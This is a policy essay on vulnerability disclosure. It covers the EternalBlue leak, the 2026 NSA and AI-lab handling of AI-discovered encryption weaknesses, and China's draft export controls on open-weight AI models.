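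In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on March 14, 2017, after a warning from the NSA. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 the WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments later attributed to North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

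Earlier disclosure would have helped because many victims hadn't installed the fix. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, most of their computers would have received the fix over the next five years through ordinary updates and replacement.

Officials knew the danger of keeping the tool and may reasonably have thought the intelligence was worth it as long as the secret was safe, so keeping it was not necessarily an institutional failure. Their decision is much harder to defend from August 2016, when they had good reason to fear that the thieves had more of the agency's tools. If the NSA had told Microsoft then, users would have had about seven more months to install a fix, and the agency would have given up a tool it was probably about to lose anyway. The agency has not explained the delay.

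The charter's questions focus on whether an adversary will discover a flaw independently. But EternalBlue's owners lost it to theft, and a government can estimate that risk honestly only if it is willing to doubt its own security.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

AI changes the trade-offs in the equities process. By mid-2026, models were finding so many software bugs that people struggled to sort, check and fix them all, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes.

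Anthropic predicted the same for cryptography research. Its Claude Mythos Preview model took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has more reason to disclose it when rivals have capable models, because they are more likely to find the same flaw. In the invented example, raising the yearly chance of this from 5.7 to 20 percent would make it reckless to keep a secret that had been sensible to keep. A single flaw is also worth less to a spy agency that can easily find others.

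But disclosure does less good when the manufacturer already has a backlog of reports. A new report may sit for months while more people learn about the flaw, and each of them could leak it. A government that wants to protect its citizens may then help more by sending a tested fix, or by pointing out which reports are urgent, than by sending another report.

The equities board also can't debate thousands of flaws one by one. If the NSA's models found as many as Anthropic's, the government would need a default, such as disclosing every flaw unless an agency makes a special case for secrecy. But an overloaded board could just as easily end up keeping flaws secret because nobody has reviewed them yet.

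### From private reports to rumours

Many software bugs are coding mistakes that one company can correct. A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to fix because it affects every product that uses the method, however well the code is written. The only full remedy is to replace the method everywhere.

The world had already begun one such replacement. If engineers can build big enough quantum computers, the machines will solve some of the mathematical problems that older encryption relies on. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should resist them, and NIST published its first standards for it in 2024. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record.

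That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. This stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Meanwhile, on July 28, Anthropic published two papers in full after consulting the US government and industry. The papers described the attack on weakened AES and an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the AI cut its effective key length in half in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. Neither attack required any product to change, because HAWK was only a candidate and the AES attack worked on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. Anthropic ended by asking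 what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects. The question may have been about a real case, since the labs were already talking to the NSA around that time.

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises both reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

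It isn't clear how much of the work the NSA wanted the companies to stop. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes the pause as restricting the work to tightly defined teams, which is different from a complete halt. The Times relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause, but that it is unclear whether all of them did.

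After the request, rumours spread online that an AI had broken a major cipher. On November 30 Anthropic published papers on a different subject, a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers judged it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic's announcement calmed the rumours for two days.

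### Two statements on one day

On December 2 the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

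The same day, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA published a joint statement. They wrote that, in their current assessment, recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. They also praised American leadership in AI and called for upgrading the country's digital infrastructure.

The two texts don't strictly contradict each other. A danger that is years away can require work to start now if the work also takes years. The texts also had different readers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that national security systems handle things like intelligence, weapons and military command, where messages may stay sensitive for decades. Most people's online shopping doesn't need that much protection. But the agencies did not explain the difference to the public,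 and most readers had no reason to know that "national security systems" is a legal category that excludes their bank.

The NSA's accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for these systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not write that anyone had broken or weakened them. Matishak and Martin couldn't tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published research, though they noticed that the guidance left the post-quantum standards unchanged. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, an anonymous American official said the warning concerned a different discovery.

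Readers guessed at what the NSA had left out. The headline of *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond anything the NSA had written. On the same day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who called the situation "a big deal" and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." The post also confirmed that the government or the labs had briefed some companies but not the public.

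Bitcoin fell below $52,000 that week as the warnings spread, according to Faisal, though other news may have contributed and Faisal doesn't separate the effects. Because the warnings named no algorithm, they cast some suspicion on all of them, including the sound ones. Cryptocurrencies depend on digital signatures to show who owns what, so their holders had reason to worry.

Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade on the day of the warning. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told the Financial Times more than Washington had told the public. He said the discovery was new and valid, concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's papers, and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws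 'have always existed'*).

### The companies' statement

In a rare joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's November 30 papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any algorithm.

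Anthropic (2026), which posted the text, and OpenAI also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to stop those and their other models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

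The statement also included an apparent reply to the NSA. The companies cited the view of Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of computing's Turing Award, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as a sign that the companies were still testing their models on encryption. The White House then shared the statement on social media, although it contained an argument against something the administration had reportedly asked for. Either the White House didn't mind the disagreement, or the two sides had already settled it.

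### Silence, a warning or full publication

The value of a warning depends partly on which messages attackers have already stored. An intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it can break the encryption. American agencies had warned about this before the AI findings. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), for example, warned about the threat from quantum computers.

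The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Some messages are in danger if x + y > z, where x is the number of years messages have to stay secret, y is the number of years the switch to new encryption takes, and z is the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption.

Suppose messages must stay secret for five years, switching to new encryption takes four, and an adversary needs seven to break the current encryption. Only messages sent in the third and fourth years could be read while they still need to be secret. A warning that shortens the switch to three years halves this exposed traffic, and one that shortens it to two eliminates it. Now suppose AI cuts the adversary's wait from seven years to four. Messages sent during the past year are then already in danger, and no government announcement can protect those the adversary has copied.

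So delay does harm even when nobody can break the encryption yet, because each month of silence lets foreign governments store another month of traffic. Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News (*NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*) that the data adversaries had already stolen was "on an even tighter clock than before".

The government and the companies had roughly these options:

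| Option | What defenders can do | What rivals learn | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Keep to the existing timetable, with deadlines from 2030 | Nothing directly | Vulnerable traffic builds up, and rivals may find the flaws first |
| Warning without details | Speed up the whole switch | That AI has found flaws in methods now in use | Confusion, and suspicion of sound methods too |
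| Naming the method but not the attack | Replace the most exposed systems first | Where to look | Alarm among its users, who can't switch quickly |
| Full publication | Check the claim and judge the danger for themselves | The attack itself | Attackers with enough computing power can use it before slow users switch |

By staying silent, the NSA could have protected its chance to use the flaws. The agency also collects foreign traffic, and a public warning encourages other governments to upgrade their encryption. In the threshold models, that upgrade is a countermeasure that could destroy most of the secret's value. But the NSA would keep whatever it has already stored, and its targets had been hearing the same advice about quantum computers for years, so the agency probably lost less by issuing the warning than it seems.

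The secret was also unlikely to last. Two companies had found weaknesses separately within a short time. If they found the same one, a third laboratory could probably find it too, and if they found different ones, there are likely to be more. IBM's technique stayed hidden for 16 years because very few people were looking for it, but by 2026 any laboratory with a strong enough model could look. Nobody has published a comparison of American and Chinese models at codebreaking, but if the gap is months, as it seems to be in general ability, the secret would not last long enough for the encryption to be replaced.

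Theft could shorten the time further. The findings were stored on private companies' computers, and CBS News noted that AI companies had recently been vulnerable to hackers. The NSA had failed to protect its own secret, EternalBlue, so it had little reason to assume that the companies would do better with a more valuable one.

Full publication has the best record in cryptography. People trust ciphers that have survived public attack, and outsiders can check a published flaw. That is why Anthropic released the HAWK and AES attacks in July. But a software bug usually has a manufacturer who can prepare a repair before the announcement, and the weaknesses of December 2026 don't. Many devices can't change their encryption, so owners would have to replace the hardware. The NSA told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor whatever they couldn't fix at once. Publishing an attack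 in those conditions would help attackers before it helped defenders, unless the attack took too much computing power for anyone to use, and the public can't tell whether it did.

Nobody named the affected method. The name would help a bank with a thousand systems to replace decide which to replace first. But it would also show rivals where to point their models, and knowing that a flaw exists makes it much easier to justify the effort of looking for it. The case for naming the method gets stronger as more people switch away from it, and stronger still if there are signs that a rival has found the flaw.

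A warning without details was therefore probably the best choice available. It is close to one of the charter's intermediate options, telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. Whichever method was at fault, people could switch to the post-quantum standards, which were ready and unaffected by the weaknesses. Without that alternative, a vague warning would have frightened people without giving them anything useful to do.

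### Pausing the research

A halt would have left no finished method for anyone to steal. It would also have allowed more time for the switch, provided that rivals were not close behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI are right that a pause at two companies doesn't stop anyone else. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. If Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind, a long American pause could let them find the next weakness first, and they might not announce it. Testing unreleased models also lets defenders see early what similar models will be able to do once many people have them.

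The argument is weaker against the narrower request. A small team working with the NSA would keep finding flaws, but fewer people would know about them. The companies would give up their freedom to publish, and the public would lose its assurance that somebody outside the agency knows. According to Faisal, the Times reported that the NSA had spent months running its own AI tests of encryption standards and kept the results closely guarded. If the labs stopped or worked only under the agency's supervision, the NSA might be the only body that knew of the next weakness, and it would still have both of its old reasons to consider when deciding what to do about it.

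The equities process is supposed to prevent the NSA from making that choice alone, but it fits this case poorly. The charter assumes there is a manufacturer to notify, and an encryption method may have thousands. If a company reports a flaw in confidence, the flaw might also fall under the exception for agreements with private partners. The civilian departments would then learn only that the number of exceptions had risen by one. When describing their dealings with the government, the companies mention close consultation on what to disclose and when, but not the board.

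### How far the mixed messages were a failure

Four facts that the companies published three days later would have prevented most of the confusion of December 2: the flaws were mathematical, they didn't affect the post-quantum standards, they were unrelated to Anthropic's papers, and they posed no immediate threat to the public. The government knew all four on December 2 and had included the last in one of its own statements. Publishing the other three in a single text, with one sentence for owners of classified networks and another for everybody else, would have told rivals very little, because they could already infer from the NSA's unchanged advice that the post-quantum standards were sound.

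Haste explains some of the minor flaws in the NSA's warning. VandeHei reports that the agency issued it sooner than even the companies expected, and the rumours may have left it little choice. But the administration had been discussing the findings with the labs since the summer and could have had a text ready in case of a leak.

The two texts probably differ partly because each office was following its routine. The NSA regularly sends technical advisories to the owners of national security systems, who know what "immediately accelerate" means for a purchasing plan. The White House cyber office writes for the public and had good reason to avoid a panic. Nobody seems to have compared the two texts as an outsider would. This is an inference from the texts, since no account of the drafting has come out.

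Judged by what officials wanted and knew, the mixed messages were a small institutional failure. They spoiled an otherwise sound choice, and the better option was available and would have taken little effort. The confusion lasted a few days, some investors probably sold in alarm, and eight of the largest technology companies supported the upgrade anyway. The lasting harm may be that people take the next warning less seriously. The software developer Filippo Valsorda told the Wall Street Journal that such a statement was "not business as usual", and the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that it was "quite rare". Such warnings work because they are rare and taken seriously, so the NSA has an interest in not having to explain them afterwards through anonymous officials.

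### What outsiders cannot judge

The public doesn't know which encryption methods are affected or how much computing power an attack would need. VandeHei's sources thought the labs could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, which could mean a month of one data centre or far more than any company owns. A deadline of 2030 looks late if a large state could carry out the attack, but if the attack needs too much computing power to be practical, the warning mainly brought forward work that was necessary anyway.

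Outsiders don't know whether the labs complied with the request to pause, or whether the request still stands. It is also unclear whether other governments had found the same flaws. If Beijing or Moscow had found them, they would have little reason to say so, since a government that can read its rivals' messages benefits when those rivals think their messages are secure.

The companies withheld the discovery dates, and there is a security reason to do so, since a date could help a rival estimate how capable a model has to be to find the flaws. But Congress or the public would need the dates to judge the government's conduct. If the labs confirmed the weaknesses in November, officials warned people within weeks. If they confirmed them in July, the government and the companies let everyone else go on sending vulnerable messages for about four months, and would need a good reason for the wait.

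## China's open-weight models and its 2026 export rules

Chinese companies had been publishing the weights of many of their best models for more than a year before their government seriously considered limits. By the summer of 2026 officials in Beijing were discussing limits with the companies. In October they proposed a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced models, but promised to approve open releases almost automatically.

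### What China gained by giving models away

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with downloadable weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that DeepSeek showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than foreigners, and probably many officials in Beijing, had assumed. Anyone with enough chips could run R1 and check its abilities, which made the release more convincing than a claim alone would have been.

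Later releases won users abroad. Countries without a frontier laboratory have to build on foreign models, and the Chinese ones are free to download. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten launched the country's largest model, which was partly government-funded, in March 2026. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen, a model family from the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

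Publishing model weights also helps Chinese companies cope with a shortage of chips. A company that sells access to its model has to supply computing power for every customer, while one that publishes the weights leaves that to the users. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, and Webster notes that they struggle to serve customers and train the next model at the same time. He adds that the attention from open releases helps start-ups find investors and staff, that Qwen users may buy Alibaba's cloud services, and that cheap Chinese models threaten American companies' high prices.

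Chinese developers who build on each other's published models also need less from American suppliers, and Washington can't switch those models off as it did Fable 5. But they still depend partly on American companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). In September Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models to Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation.

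### Why the gain shrinks near the frontier

Open release suits a developer that is far behind better than one near the front, as the model by Mladenovic and colleagues predicts. A developer near the front also gives up more revenue, because customers would now pay for the models it gives away. The prestige of open release probably fades too, because by mid-2026 a strong Chinese model was no longer the surprise that R1 had been.

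Open-weight models also become more dangerous as they improve. In July, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen that as open models approach the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can block a hacker's account, but Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

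Hackers may eventually use China's open-weight models against Chinese targets. If a country's companies publish a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, anyone hostile to its government can use it, including people without an AI lab.

The shortage of chips, though, gives Chinese companies a reason to keep publishing weights. A company that stops has to run its models for foreign customers itself, and since November 19 a new American rule has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. American pressure therefore makes Chinese models worth guarding but also harder to sell as a closed service.

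### From private talks to a public draft

On July 8 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month talking to leading technology companies, including Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, about limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models. According to the version in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also discussed treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and feared Washington might use it against Chinese interests.

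In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed sorting models by danger, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal.

Nine days after the Reuters report, China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was to "ensure security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Some foreign readers concluded that Beijing had settled on open weights, and Homeland Security Newswire describes Xi's encouragement as unconditional. Webster disagrees, and the text of the speech supports him. Webster also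 traces the phrase about open source to a government plan from 2017, years before the debate over the weights of language models. He thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to combine them.

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, a list that China has kept since 2001. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment.

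### Which models the draft covers

The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists the main ones. The bans would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for use in those systems. They would also cover models trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data that matters most to national security. Technologies needing a licence would include tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation software for Chinese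 minority languages.

For large models in general, an export needs a licence if the model passes any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, worked out which models pass at least one.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations used in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses strong models that needed little computing |
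| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 | Companies can choose to build smaller models |
| Top ten in the world on some ranking | Depends on the ranking | The ministries don't say whose rankings count |

The first threshold is a round number that American policy had already used, and it seems intended more for future models than for existing ones. Chinese training runs would have to grow fivefold to reach it. At fourfold growth a year, that would take about 14 months, but the chip restrictions make such growth unlikely.

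The parameter threshold has more effect because Chinese companies often use mixture-of-experts designs, in which a very large model activates only a small part of itself for each task. One of the four models over the limit, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion at a time, as its name indicates, so its total size is a better guide to its ability than the computing used to train it. But size can also mislead. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said it matched models with 2 to 3 trillion. GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, would be over the limit.

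The ranking threshold could cover a very wide range of models. A model qualifies if it is in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, or training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that ranking organisations often disagree, and that counting popularity could bring in fairly weak models. A company could therefore need a licence because its model had become cheap and popular, which is what the open releases were meant to achieve. The vagueness gives officials discretion but makes it harder for companies to know whether they need a licence.

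### What stays exempt

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it takes a model abroad. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Chinese portal's copy of the commerce ministry's questions and answers, gives the principle that a licence is necessary when restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model above one of the thresholds, the proposal works like this:

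| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Hands the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

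The controls do not cover anything already made public through open release or academic papers. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, but its published weights are exempt.

The Chinese draft rules differ sharply from Washington's June order on Fable 5, which stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights had never been available. Under the draft, foreigners can use China's strongest models without restriction, but the government wants to control who holds the weights. A foreign government could still learn what a Chinese model can do by paying for access, but it would find it much harder to learn how the model works or to run it in secret.

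The promise of automatic licences for open releases matters most to foreign developers, and it is the least certain part of the proposed rules. The ministry said exporters could go ahead as soon as they filed. Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what that would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He thought the paperwork could delay or prevent Chinese companies' work with global cloud providers. These providers like to have a new model ready to sell on the day of its release, so they need the weights before they are public, when the exemption for public technology doesn't yet apply.

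### Registration before the rule

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement covers transferring ownership to a foreigner, licensing the technology for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that a company had begun but not finished. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

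Registration lets officials see what is leaving the country, but unlike a licensing system, the announcement doesn't give them a general power to refuse. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. That is plausible, because a government whose companies publish models whenever they like has no list of who has received what technology privately.

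The announcement did not make clear whether developers must register the publication of weights as an export. The form has a space for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed both open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek, so registration did not give it new permission to operate abroad. The report, which was meant to reassure, suggests that the process can take less than a week, at least for two well-known companies that the state wanted to mention. It does not show how many others had applied, or whether officials had quietly talked anyone out of a release.

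There was no sign by early December that the commerce ministry had issued a final catalogue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, still describes the catalogue as a proposal, though the wording suggests that the law firm wrote the article before the consultation closed. The ministry did act on a related technology. On November 30 it announced that exporters would need licences from December 29 for certain legged robots and the software that trains and controls them, according to *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* in Singapore's 联合早报. Those controls come under separate rules for goods with military and civilian uses.

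### How companies changed their releases

Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November, found that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker offensive hacking skills. Tencent cut such functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Alibaba went furthest by releasing its latest flagship Qwen without weights, so outsiders can't download the full version.

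Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the October draft, and the dates fit for Tencent and Moonshot. Z.ai took its precautions two months before the draft, though after the summer talks it attended. Companies also had their own reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models were nearing the point where they could do real harm. A Chinese company whose model helps shut down a foreign hospital will also lose customers, regardless of Beijing's view. Alibaba may simply want people to pay for its best model.

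Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from an open model's training data balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. People with access to the model's weights can train the missing abilities back in if they have the necessary data and expertise.

Weakening models before release also limits what foreigners can learn from them. If Moonshot has removed hacking ability from the public version of its next model, tests like the British and American ones on Kimi K3 will show only how much ability Moonshot left in. The company and the government may each keep a stronger version. Estimates that put China several months behind are based on released models, so they could become less reliable even if the true gap stays the same.

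### Who wanted what

The commerce ministry led the summer talks and wrote the draft with the science ministry. Expanding the catalogue also expands the commerce ministry's own work. The ministry publicly gave two aims, keeping AI safe and supporting open source. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports its warning that malicious-code tools could reach "non-state actors". Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so this is the official account of the motive. The rest of the ministry's October programme, which included controls on tunnel-boring machines and dredgers, is further evidence of its aims.

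The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, seems more concerned with where companies and money go. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. The commission's officials attended the summer talks, and in November it said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. The draft would also give the commerce ministry a say in cases like Manus, because transferring ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner would count as an export.

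There is less evidence about the other agencies. The science ministry signed the announcement, and it usually assesses the technology in these reviews. The security services presumably care about theft and Mythos, but Reuters named only the commerce and planning ministries as present at the talks. According to Akin, the Chinese military's equipment department joined the October announcement on drones but not the one on AI. The military may have had little interest in the AI list, or it may have given its views in private.

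Provincial governments matter because they review export licence applications. Under rules from 2009, a company applies to its provincial commerce department, which assesses the application with the provincial science department. When ByteDance needed a licence in 2020 for the technology behind TikTok, it applied to Beijing's city government. A province that depends on an AI company for jobs and taxes may favour approving its exports, but this is a guess based on its incentives, and the national leadership is unlikely to leave a case it cares about to local officials.

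Companies have had some influence on the rules. The ministry said it had listened to the main ones before it published, and the exemptions for apps, cloud services and open releases are what a company selling abroad would have asked for. But the companies want different things. Alibaba can keep a model closed because it has a cloud business, while a start-up with few chips needs the attention that open release brings.

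The public record is thin. Outsiders know about the summer talks from three anonymous people, and about the first registrations from an account close to state television. In Washington, by contrast, leaked memos, a lawsuit, angry letters from Congress and named officials made it possible to work out roughly who had won an argument. Nobody has published the comments on the Chinese draft, and no minister has complained in public. Foreign analysts therefore have to infer what happened from the text, which may make the government look more united than it is.

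### Silence about military capabilities

China's openness about commercial AI doesn't extend to its armed forces. The government has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. In January 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and took 12 days to confirm it. When foreigners ask for numbers, Chinese officials usually answer that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities, and point to China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

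Chinese strategists justify secrecy by arguing that transparency favours the stronger side. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has explained how uncertainty about its size protects a small nuclear force. Wu Riqiang argued in a 2013 article that China's deterrent depended on an enemy never being sure that a first strike would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons.

Suppose an attacker destroys each missile it has located 95 percent of the time. If it knows that its rival has exactly 20 missiles and where they are, it has a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. Against 400 missiles, the chance is practically zero, so full disclosure would endanger the small force but barely affect the large one. If the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the small force includes missiles it can't find, its chance of destroying them all falls to at most about 18 percent.

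The argument for concealment is sound for small forces that an enemy can destroy, but weaker for everything else a government might want to hide. It has also weakened for China as its arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, several times as many as a decade or two earlier. China has since become more willing to show its nuclear forces. In September 2024 it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test there in more than 40 years, and a year later it paraded nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air.

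Chinese AI companies have moved in the opposite direction, disclosing the most while they were behind and holding more back as they caught up. This is because an American laboratory gains very little from downloading a second-rate model, whereas an enemy that learns where a missile is can destroy it.

Much less information is public about China's military AI. China's 2019 defence white paper describes a shift towards "intelligent" warfare but doesn't describe any system. To study the subject in 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University had to use the army's published purchase contracts. Published models do indicate the military's minimum capability, because it can use any model Alibaba releases to the public. Foreign planners can measure what those models do, but they have to guess what else the military has.

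When China reveals a capability, it isn't always clear that the whole government knows about it. In January 2011 the air force made the first test flight of its J-20 stealth fighter while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was visiting Beijing. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about the flight and got the impression that the civilians in the room were surprised.

### Control, leverage or poor coordination

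The October draft looks most like an attempt at strategic control, in which China keeps spreading most of its AI while the state gains a hold on the most capable and dangerous parts. The ministry's numerical thresholds, the exemptions and the earlier consultation fit this interpretation well. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who see the draft as a routine adjustment by a country that once mostly imported technology and now exports it too. The treatment of open release fits the strategic control interpretation less well, because a government mainly afraid of losing control of strong models would be unlikely to promise automatic licences for the one kind of export that nobody can reverse.

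Others think Beijing is looking for bargaining leverage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) suggests that Chinese regulators have been looking for other sources of leverage as countries work to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths, the metals Beijing has used to put pressure on them. Beijing used the same catalogue this way in August 2020, when Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok. It added content-recommendation technology to the list and so gained a say in any deal. The promise of easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, could be the incentive side of the same policy. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, writes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow now "but is making clear that it can".

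The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) denies aiming at any particular country, but it would deny this whether or not it were true. A better objection is that open weights give China little leverage. Rakuten keeps its copy of DeepSeek V3 whatever Beijing does. China could withhold only future models, and threatening to do so would push customers towards other suppliers. The threat would have some force because models go out of date quickly, but much less than a threat to stop shipping metals that factories use up every day. It would be weaker still against the United States, which has better models. MOFCOM has responded to American plans to investigate and sanction Chinese companies over distillation by accusing Washington of politicising trade and technology.

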